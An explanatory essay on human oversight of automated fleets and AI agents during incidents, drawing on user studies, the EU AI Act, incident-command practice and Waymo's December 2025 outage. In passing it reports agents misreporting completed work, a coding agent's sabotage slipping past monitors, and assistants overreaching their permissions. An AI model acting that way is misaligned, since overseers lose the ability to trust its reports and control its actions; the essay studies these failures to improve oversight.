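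Frequent replanning raised workload and lowered the performance of the whole network. Operators who ignored the prompts and rapidly imposed their own plans did worse than those who mostly went along with the system. Replanning for a fleet is a command task, not hands-on work in the usual sense, so intervening too often can evidently use up a supervisor's attention even if she never steers a vehicle.

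But participants chose how often to override. Those with video game experience tended to cooperate more with the system, and they may simply have been better at the task. The scheduler was also working as designed, so accepting its timing was usually sensible. This was routine supervision of a busy mission, and a supervisor who overrode a faulty payments agent just as often might be right to do so.

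Four experiments in the meta-analysis found no effect of automation on awareness, including one by Cummings and Mitchell (2007) on scheduling for several unmanned aircraft.

Field exercises have given one person far more machines to supervise. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) studied commanders in exercises with one person in charge of more than 100 ground and air vehicles. The exercises were part of a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, and took place at Army sites built for urban training. According to Oregon State University, the commanders reported their workload, stress and fatigue every ten minutes, and in the final exercise sensors also recorded physiological signs of workload.

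IEEE Spectrum reported that commanders were overloaded only 3% of the time during one especially demanding exercise lasting several days. In Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*, Adams said that commanders' workload frequently crossed the overload threshold, but for only a few minutes at a time, and that they completed their missions. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), by another team in the same programme, describes a field experiment in which a single operator commanded over 150 vehicles.

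These numbers are far above what the fan-out formula would suggest for robots that each need a minute of attention. The formula assumes a separate interaction for every robot, but the commanders chose "plays", which are prepared manoeuvres for groups of vehicles. If 120 vehicles work in six groups of 20, the commander has six things to keep in mind. The ferry supervisor could prepare plays too, such as one command that stops every agent with permission to change bookings.

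Adams said the commanders weren't driving individual vehicles, because no one could do that with so many, but they could make minor adjustments to a play. Their average workload would be less informative about the two roles than how often they focused on a single vehicle and what they missed while they did. Completing the mission isn't enough evidence either, since a swarm can reach its objective even when its commander has lost track of several robots, whereas a company with one payments agent has no other agent to fall back on.

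The importance of the 3% figure also depends on when the overload occurs. Over ten hours, a commander overloaded 3% of the time would be overloaded for 18 minutes. That would hardly matter if those minutes fell at random, but they could come when several things go wrong together and the commander is most needed. The exercises were demanding, but they were planned missions with trained commanders, so they can't show how someone would cope with a swarm that had begun to misbehave.

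### Measuring what a supervisor knows

Studies of AI supervision often measure awareness by asking people how aware they felt. This is much easier than testing what they knew. *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025) describes both methods. One is to pause the task, blank the screens and ask factual questions, as the Halden staffing study did with reactor crews. The other is a questionnaire, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, whose score is:

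awareness = understanding − (demand on attention − supply of attention)

The formula can lower a busy person's score even when she understands everything. Suppose two supervisors both rate their understanding at 15 and their supply of attention at 12. One has a quiet night and rates demand at 8, so she scores 19. The other is handling an incident and rates demand at 18, so she scores 9, though she may know just as much. A study that used this score to compare command with hands-on work would partly be measuring workload.

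*Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) examined the components of situational awareness separately in people watching for hazards with different kinds of autonomous vehicles. Situational awareness scores were lower with some vehicles than others because demand was higher and understanding was poorer, not because people supplied less attention. Telling them to concentrate harder would therefore not have addressed the problem.

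### Several language-model agents at once

The recent experiments on AI agents built on language models all concern routine work. None from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare command with hands-on work when one person supervises several such agents during an emergency. The experiments show what supervisors tend to notice without time pressure.

In *ParallelPilot*'s main experiment, 16 developers had 20 minutes to work on each of two sets of six programming tickets. They did one set with ordinary coding tools and the other with a tool that helped plan the work, recorded what the agents did, and showed which agents had finished or needed a reply. At their busiest, they used an average of 2.31 agents with the ordinary tools and 3.25 with the new one. They also completed more tickets with the new tool, an average of 5.7 instead of 4.2.

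| Self-rating, from 1 to 7 | Ordinary tools | With the new tool |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed when agents finished or needed a reply | 3.6 | 6.2 |
| Had a clear picture of overall progress | 3.4 | 6.1 |
| Knew what each agent was working on | 4.0 | 5.1 |
| Felt in control | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| Succeeded in redirecting agents | 3.9 | 4.1 |

The improvements in the top two rows were large. The increase in the third was just short of significance after correction for multiple tests, and those in the last two could easily be due to chance. The developers felt they knew where their agents had got to, but felt no better able to change what the agents were doing.

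The experiment also did not test whether participants knew if the work was right, because neither condition required them to review the code. In Endsley's terms, the display helped most with perception. One participant preferred the ordinary tools and reported "not thinking as hard" when working at a higher level. At the ferry company, a display like this would show that the database agent was busy and needed nothing from its supervisor, even while it was deleting valid bookings.

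The numbers of agents are also small. Eight of the 14 more experienced developers interviewed beforehand usually ran three sessions at once, so the ferry supervisor's six agents would be a lot even without an incident.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, did check the results. Twelve people, all familiar with AI agents, each ran three tasks at the same time with an agent that uses a web browser. They asked it to put a particular pizza in a shopping basket, list all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site, and compare annual aquarium passes with daily tickets. Of the 31 attempts that didn't run out of time or hit technical trouble, people and agent together got 16 wrong. Only one of the nine pizza orders failed, but ten of the twelve aquarium comparisons did.

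The single failure with the pizza shows how a supervisor can go wrong by relying on reports. The participant believed the agent's log, which recorded that it had added three items to the basket, but the basket held only two. The ferry supervisor would make the same mistake if she accepted a message that the duplicates were gone without counting the valid bookings.

No participant did the tasks one at a time for comparison, so it is unclear whether multitasking caused the errors. Participants did say the agent's account of its work was long and repetitive, and one found it hard to catch up after missing something.

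Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then designed a clearer display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a final study of 12 people, participants found errors faster with it, by about 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy improved by only 0.18. When they missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident that the agent was right. These figures are rough because the study was so small. But a supervisor who trusts a clear display more than it deserves has less reason to check the work it summarizes, which could cancel some of the benefit of better information.

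### Which errors people catch

*Looks Fine to Me* tested whether people notice a coding agent's mistakes. In its main experiment, 36 people each used an agent on six small programming tasks. Two of the agent's solutions were correct, two had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and two had a silent defect, which the checks did not catch. The instructions had warned that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code.

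Participants resolved 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). They usually didn't realize when they had failed, and rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 after 34 of the 43 misses. Beginners resolved 17% of the defects and advanced programmers 57%, but each group had only six or seven people. How often people used AI agents in their own work made no apparent difference.

Participants took 10.8 minutes on average for tasks in which they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes for tasks in which they missed it. Part of that difference may be the time spent on the repair itself. The share of time spent without typing is more informative, at 62% when participants resolved the defect and 43% when they missed it. They probably used the pauses to read the code or think through the requirements. This gives some support to having a supervisor step back in the middle of a repair, although the evidence concerns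 errors in the task at hand and not in other parts of a system.

People seemed to be more careful after a visible failure, but only briefly. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had failed its checks, but only one of 11 when a correct solution had come between the failure and the defect. The second figure is weak evidence because it comes from only eleven tasks and six people. If the pattern holds, the ferry supervisor will be most alert to errors by other agents just after the double charges are discovered. The supervisor will also be most tempted to start the repair then, so a quick check of all six agents should probably come first.

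A warning might replace the colleague who speaks up, but people can ignore it. *ParallelPilot* cites a study of more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect sabotage by a coding agent. Even when a monitor explicitly warned them, 56% accepted the malicious code, and they said they hadn't thought much about the alerts.

Supervision can improve results without improving awareness. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people watched an agent use websites designed to trick visitors, for example through manipulative default settings. In 14 of 16 tasks, they were less likely to fall for the tricks when they supervised the agent. However, they were less aware of the tricks because they had to divide their attention between the agent's written plan and its actions on the screen. They showed attentional tunneling even though the agent was doing the hands-on work. They avoided some tricks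 without identifying them, which becomes a problem when a similar trick appears in a form that the agent can't handle.

### Approving every step or only the exceptions

A supervisor can make an agent ask before every action or only before doubtful ones. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) surveyed software practitioners and found that 30.8% of respondents reviewed changes step by step. Interviewees tended to supervise the agent less closely as they grew more confident in it. Several skipped its explanations because there was too much to read, and one said that following an agent too closely turned its user into its maintainer.

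Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared ways of supervising an AI assistant in an experiment. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, each supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions in an ordinary day of email and travel. Seven of the actions were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the assistant had been asked to do, such as reading bank transactions or permanently deleting an old timesheet. One group was asked to approve or refuse every action, and a second saw only the actions that an AI model passed on to them. A third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action.

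| Arrangement | Requests per person | Time spent | Overreach blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18 | 142 s | 60% |
| Approve the exceptions | 10 | 120 s | 54% |
| Write rules in advance | 10.9 | 129 s, including the rules | 40% |

Asking people to approve only the exceptions nearly halved the number of requests and gave roughly the same protection. The difference in protection, six percentage points, is probably too small to distinguish from chance, because the margins of error on Yan's other comparisons are about 11 or 12 points. People spent about 8 seconds on each request when everything needed their approval and 12 seconds when only exceptions did, but the extra time did not visibly make them stricter.

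This comparison makes oversight by exception look better than it may be in practice. Yan had the model sort the actions before the experiment, and it referred all seven cases of overreach to the participants. A model that missed some would have let them through without anyone seeing them. The participants also had nothing else to do. A supervisor busy with a repair would benefit more from eight fewer interruptions, but might give each remaining request less thought.

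Neither arrangement made people block overreach reliably. They approved over 40% of the overreach they saw, perhaps because some of it seemed helpful. When people had to approve every action, 30 of 34 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, though the task hadn't called for it. Overreach like this isn't necessarily harmful, so approving 40% of it doesn't mean that people let through 40% of the dangerous actions.

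Writing rules in advance gave the weakest protection, mostly because people avoided making decisions ahead of time. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the assistant then asked for permission to overreach, they approved 67% of the requests, compared with 40% among people who were asked to approve each action. Yan added participants to the rule-writing group after random assignment, so differences between the participants could explain part of the gap.

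Only 16 of the 140 rules were "never" rules, but they blocked 31 cases of overreach without needing anyone's attention at the time. A ferry company could forbid its agents to delete a passenger's last paid booking, and the rule would apply at 02:10 whether the supervisor was directing the response or working on the payments code.

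## How deployed AI systems are supervised when something goes wrong

A "never" rule works only if its author foresaw the action it forbids. When an AI system does something nobody foresaw, a person has to step in. European lawmakers, nuclear regulators and software companies have all written down what they expect of that person. The lawmakers and regulators mostly want the person to be able to intervene, while the software companies also specify which role the person should take.

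### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act divides responsibility for "high-risk" AI systems between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the online text of the Act's main article on human oversight, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

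- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- intervene, or stop the system so that it comes to rest in a safe state.

Monitoring and interpreting correspond roughly to perception and comprehension in Endsley's model. Nothing on the list clearly corresponds to projection, which the ferry supervisor needs in order to remember the 03:00 backup. The list also fits either role. She would be using these powers whether she watched all six agents and stopped two of them or spent the night reversing the payments agent's charges one at a time.

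The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but leaves it free to organise its own staff. Either one supervisor for six agents or a crew of four could satisfy this. The article doesn't define "support", so a lawyer might argue that it means a second person on the night shift.

Article 26 also requires a company that deploys an AI system to suspend it if the company has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed. The company must then inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. It must report a serious incident immediately, first to the provider. These duties fall on the company, so someone other than the supervisor could carry them out. If the company hasn't decided who will, it may leave them to the supervisor in the middle of the incident.

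Article 14 of the Act sets a minimum number of people only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have verified it separately, with some exceptions for police and border control. This resembles the independent check that a shift technical advisor gives a reactor crew. But the rule applies to a single decision and doesn't help a company decide who should watch the rest of the operation.

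None of this is in force yet. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, a recent amendment moved the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to August 2028 for products covered by Annex I. A ferry company's ticket service would probably not count as high-risk anyway. It will take some years to learn whether overseers with these powers handle incidents better.

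### What nuclear regulators ask about AI

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose task force wrote the 1979 rule, had an obvious opportunity to extend it to AI in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper with the Canadian and British nuclear regulators. The paper's section on human and organisational factors doesn't assign the overseer a role in an incident or repeat the advice about the broadest perspective. The paper is neither a requirement nor official guidance, and much of the section consists of points for plants to consider.

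Some of those matters are relevant to the choice between command and hands-on work. The regulators want plants to consider whether the person or the AI will notice that a person needs to intervene, and how. They also ask how control will pass from the AI to the person, and when and how it can go back. Companies could easily neglect the return of control to the AI, much as the Robinson crew neglected to check damaged equipment before restoring its power.

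The regulators also point out that many AI systems, unlike ordinary control equipment, give their users little information about how they reach an output. Reactor operators can memorise a logic circuit, readily see when it misbehaves, and check one gauge against another. A shift supervisor who stands back from the panels can still interpret what they show, but a supervisor who stands back from six AI agents may see only that they are working, which weakens the case for copying the nuclear rule.

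For the most autonomous systems, even close attention may not be enough. The paper sorts uses of AI by how autonomous the system is and how much damage its failure could do. Where both are high, people may not be able to check an output before it takes effect. Safety then depends on the AI working properly or on a more robust system that limits the damage. The regulators suggest that the best protection may often be the simplest available technology, used alongside the AI. At the ferry company, a few lines of ordinary code could block a second charge to the same card for the same booking. That would protect passengers in the first minute of the fault, before the supervisor, whatever her role, has heard of it.

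### Incident command in software companies

Software companies have dealt with many failures, and some have written much more specific rules for responding to them. *Managing Incidents*, a chapter of Google's handbook on reliable services, adapts the Incident Command System that American emergency services use. An incident commander keeps track of the overall state of the incident, coordinates the response and assigns tasks to others. An operations team makes the repairs and is the only group allowed to change the system.

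According to Google, the commander's most important responsibility is to keep a live document recording the state of the incident. The document can be messy, but it should have the most important information at the top, and several people should be able to edit it at once. Newcomers can read it instead of interrupting somebody, and a commander who has been distracted for five minutes can use it to catch up.

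*Incident Commander*, a training guide from PagerDuty, which sells incident-response software, is stricter than the 1979 nuclear rule. That rule allowed supervisors to do brief hands-on work and expected them to look at the instruments. PagerDuty's commanders must delegate all repairs, graph checks and log investigation, and work from what other people report.

PagerDuty also divides the command role. According to its *Different Roles*, a scribe keeps the timeline, and a deputy watches the timers, raises matters the commander has missed and stands ready to take command. The commander gives each task to a named person with a time limit, such as three minutes, and comes back for an answer when the time is up. This limits how long any one problem can go unexamined, even if the commander doesn't notice that somebody has become absorbed in it.

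Two of PagerDuty's other rules address problems that also occurred in nuclear control rooms. Nobody may debate the severity of an incident during the call. Responders treat it as the highest level they think it could be and correct the grade afterwards, which keeps classification from occupying the commander as it did the Robinson supervisor. If an executive starts giving orders, the commander asks, "Do you wish to take command?" The executive must then either become the commander or stop interrupting. That question could have helped the crew at Three Mile Island when senior managers filled the control room.

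### Whom to wake, and for what

Google illustrates its method with an invented engineer called Mary, who is on call when her company's data centres begin to fail. In the first version, she concentrates on the repair and has no time to think about the wider problem or tell anyone what she is doing. A colleague she doesn't know is involved makes a change that brings down the remaining servers. In the second version, Mary asks a colleague, Sabrina, to take command as soon as the second data centre fails. Mary continues the technical work while Sabrina keeps the record, informs the managers and finds more help.

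The expert does the repair herself and gives command to someone else. The ferry supervisor has so far considered waking a colleague to do the repair or switching between the two roles herself, but not this option.

Great Circle's *Why is it important to separate the Incident Commander and Tech Lead* (2018), a post by a practitioner who had handled incidents at Google and elsewhere, argues for giving these two roles to different people. By the time an on-call engineer declares an incident, they have usually opened the relevant displays and tested some explanations. If that engineer then takes command, someone else must start the investigation from scratch. A commander needs only a general understanding of the system, so someone new to the incident can take over command more quickly than the investigation. The post adds that project managers and customer-care staff can therefore serve as commanders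 too.

The argument depends on what the first person was doing before the call for help. An engineer summoned by one alarm knows about one problem, but the ferry supervisor has been watching six agents all night, and only she knows how the two faults are connected and when the backup runs. If she hands over command, she must pass on those facts. Google's procedure would help, because it requires the outgoing commander to state the handover explicitly and stay on the line until the new commander firmly acknowledges it.

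The supervisor should probably keep command if her colleague can repair the payments agent safely, and hand it over if only she can make the repair. It would be wise not to do both jobs for long. The Great Circle practitioner reports trying this several times, "always to my regret", and getting stuck in one role for many minutes while the other suffered, as we would expect from attentional narrowing and the effects of switching tasks. Combining roles is harder to avoid before the colleague arrives. Under Google's system, the commander holds every position that nobody else has taken, so a lone supervisor at 02:10 is also responsible for making repairs, keeping records and dealing with customers.

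This advice has much the same weakness as the nuclear rule. None of the sources compares incidents in which the commander stayed out of the repair with incidents in which the commander joined in. Google reports that its method reduced the average time to recovery but gives no figures, and Mary's two afternoons are fictional. PagerDuty sells products for managing incidents, and the Great Circle post ends by offering companies talks on the subject. The agreement between Google and PagerDuty is also weaker evidence than it seems, because both follow the same emergency-service model, and Google's *Incident Response*, a chapter in a companion workbook, draws on practice at both companies.

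The software evidence is better in one respect, though, because it covers successes as well as failures. The 1979 task force studied a single failure, whereas engineers at large software companies deal with incidents often and see many that end well. Experienced engineers can compare these with the ones that went badly, even if only from memory. The Great Circle post describes many incidents that a commander and one technical lead resolved quickly, sometimes before the other responders had properly started.

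### When the responders are AI agents

Both guides assign the repair to a human expert, who can acknowledge an order, object to it and say when the work is done. A company that assigns the diagnosis or repair to an AI agent would need to change several details, and some of PagerDuty's stricter rules would become risky.

The first concerns who may change the system. Google calls uncoordinated changes "freelancing". A well-meaning colleague makes one such change in Google's story, whereas AI agents that act on their own initiative make them all the time, because the company deployed them to do so. While the ferry supervisor's colleague repairs the payments agent, the server agent may still be adding servers and the update agent may be about to install new software. To follow Google's rule that only one team changes the system, the supervisor would first have to freeze every agent she hasn't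 assigned to the response.

It is also harder to check that an agent has finished a task. PagerDuty's commander follows up by asking, "Have you finished?" An engineer has usually checked before answering, but an agent can report success when the work is incomplete, as one did with a pizza order in the experiments on web-browsing agents. A commander who is not allowed to look at graphs would have no way to find out. A supervisor of agents should therefore make an exception to this rule and watch at least one independent figure that no agent under repair can alter. For the ferry company, this could be the count of valid bookings, kept by a separate program.

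Time limits need changing too. Three minutes is short for a person reading logs, but a database agent could delete thousands of bookings in that time. A limit on the number of actions would be safer. The agent could stop for review after 20 deletions, however quickly it made them.

PagerDuty also lets an intern be a commander, provided the intern has the training. This is reasonable if a human expert judges the diagnosis. But if an agent produces the diagnosis and the commander is the only person awake, the commander has to judge it. An inexperienced commander may miss errors, as the beginners in the coding experiment missed most of the silent defects. A company that gives more of its technical work to agents may therefore need more technical commanders, unless it pays for a second person who can judge the diagnosis.

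Keeping the incident record is much safer for an agent than making repairs, because a missed entry does less harm than deleting the wrong table, and people can correct the record as they read it. Software can also monitor the deputy's timers, including one for the 03:00 backup.

### Waymo and the San Francisco power cut

In December 2025, many of Waymo's driverless taxis needed help at the same time. The taxis drive themselves but can request advice from remote staff. They treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a taxi first requests confirmation from the staff that it may proceed, and waits for a reply.

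On 20 December a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. The most detailed timeline comes from Waymo (2026), in a filing that the company's lawyers wrote in answer to questions from a judge at the state's Public Utilities Commission:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | The first traffic lights were out, but Waymo's cars had no notable trouble with them |
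| About 15:00 | Waymo began calling cars back because its own facilities had lost power |
| About 17:00 | Requests for confirmation rose far above normal, and replies slowed |
| About 17:55 | Waymo suspended its service and stepped up efforts to park or recall the cars |
| Next day | Service resumed, except where the power was still out |

The filing doesn't explain why the requests rose at about 17:00. The sun sets around then in late December and evening traffic was probably building, either of which may have made the junctions harder to judge.

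Such a queue can grow quickly. Suppose, using invented figures, that the remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute and the cars send 25. After 20 minutes, 100 cars are waiting, and a new request takes five minutes to reach the front. The queue eventually stops growing, but only because cars stuck at one junction, where they hold up other traffic, can't reach the next one and send another request.

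Estimates of fan-out, the number of systems one person can supervise, assume that those systems need attention at different times. According to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency* (2026), Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars across the country, or one for every 43. If each reply took 30 seconds, every car would have to run for 21 minutes between requests for one operator to keep up. If a power cut shortened that interval to five minutes, the operator could manage only 11 cars. The staffing figure is uncertain, however. SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, reports that Waymo's representatives declined to give the ratio of operators to cars at the same public hearing in March 2026.

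### Car by car, or the whole fleet?

Waymo's filing reports 1,593 stops in the affected area between noon and 23:00, among the 829 cars that spent any time there. A stop counts if it lasts at least two minutes and the car can't proceed without outside help. KQED and SFCTA report more than 1,500 stalled cars, but they probably confused stops with vehicles, since the cars averaged almost two stops each.

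Over 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the rest. KQED reported 62 retrievals by Waymo's own crews or tow trucks and two by the city's emergency workers. So most stops ended because of help for individual cars or a change in the traffic. The filing doesn't show which, because some stops had causes other than dark traffic lights, and Waymo says it can't always tell whether a car needed the help it received.

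Addressing the cause of the cars' requests, rather than answering them one at a time, required a decision about the whole fleet. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a blog post published three days after the power cut, explains that the company paused the service, directed the cars to pull over and park, and then returned them to its depots in waves. Parking first made sense because a car driving back to a depot would have to cross more dark junctions and might request confirmation at each one. The company doesn't give the number of stops before and after 17:55, so it isn't possible to work out how quickly this reduced the queue of requests.

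The decision came 55 minutes after the surge and almost six hours after the first lights went out. The cars had coped for five hours, and a supervisor looking at the queue at 16:00 would have found nothing wrong with it. The warning sign was that hundreds of cars shared the same reason to ask for help, so if one began to hesitate, the others probably would too. A supervisor could have anticipated the surge only by thinking about the fleet as a whole.

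Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon specialist in self-driving vehicle safety, called the incident an "operational management failure" and apparently not a fault in the cars' software (Fortune, 2025). In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith suspected something similar but made clear that he was speculating. He noticed pictures of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. To clear such a jam, somebody has to decide which car should move first, which is difficult if the company handles each car's request separately. Smith also suggested that poor methods for sorting and assigning requests could cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone. Both men were commenting from outside the company, within days of the event or from early reports.

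### Who was in charge

Waymo's accounts leave out who decided to suspend the service. The filing describes a team of incident managers, on duty around the clock, who coordinate the company's response and can call on more than 100 specialists. It omits when anyone first realised that the stalled cars had a common cause, what the team did on 20 December, and whether a manager helped answer requests. The accounts therefore don't show whether anyone commanded the response or how well they did so.

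Since the outage, Waymo has added an internal alert for a sudden rise in requests about dark traffic lights, which suggests that somebody had to notice the rise without one on the day. It can also now mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there know about the blackout and ask for help less often. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, told the March hearing that cars receiving such a message wouldn't need to contact remote assistance at dark lights, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). If that ability was new, a supervisor who fully understood the situation at 17:00 could have withdrawn the cars but couldn't have told them all about the blackout.

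People outside Waymo had information that the company needed. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency workers 31 times and that one waited 53 minutes for an answer. SFCTA lists an ambulance delayed for 40 minutes and firefighters obstructed on the way to two fires, including the substation fire. Even with an excellent display of the fleet, a manager at Waymo might not have known which of the stationary cars was in front of the ambulance. In its January filing, the company declined to speculate about what emergency workers had experienced, but by March its incident-response manager was accepting full responsibility for gaps in communication. Since July 2026, California law has required operators of driverless cars to let emergency workers reach a person within 30 seconds.

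### Absorbed, unwatched or powerless

Poor supervision during an incident can mean that the supervisor is absorbed in one task, that nobody has the overall view, or that somebody has it but can't act on it. These problems may look the same from outside, but they need different remedies. The advice to stay in command directly addresses only the first.

| Failure | Evidence that would reveal it | Remedy |
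|---|---|---|
| The supervisor is absorbed in one task | A log of what the supervisor was doing, minute by minute | Give away the task or the command |
| Nobody has the overall view | No one can name the person who was watching the whole | Assign that job before the incident, with alerts that cover all the systems |
| The overall view comes without the means to act | Someone understood the problem well before anything changed | Prepare commands, permissions and contacts in advance |

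No public evidence shows that a supervisor at Waymo became absorbed in hands-on work. The remote staff concentrated on one car at a time, but that was their job. It is unknown whether anyone had the overall view during the 55 minutes. The delay fits equally well with nobody seeing the pattern or with a manager seeing it and hoping the queue would clear. Lack of means is the best-supported of the three explanations, because the company had no quick way to give the cars the context they needed and its hotline couldn't handle the calls.

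The AI Act's stop button would give supervisors the means they lack only in some emergencies. The ferry supervisor can help a great deal by stopping two agents, because their actions are causing the harm. In San Francisco, the harm came from cars that had already stopped, so the overseers needed a command to move them out of the way. For a taxi in the middle of a junction, coming to a halt "in a safe state", as the Act puts it, would have to include leaving the junction first.

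A supervisor's ability to intervene also depends on permission. The ferry supervisor may see by 02:20 that the backup must not run, but find that only the database department can postpone it and that its staff are asleep. Her employer could fix this before an incident by giving the night supervisor the right to delay any scheduled job by 12 hours. Telling her to keep the broadest perspective would not stop the deletions from becoming permanent.
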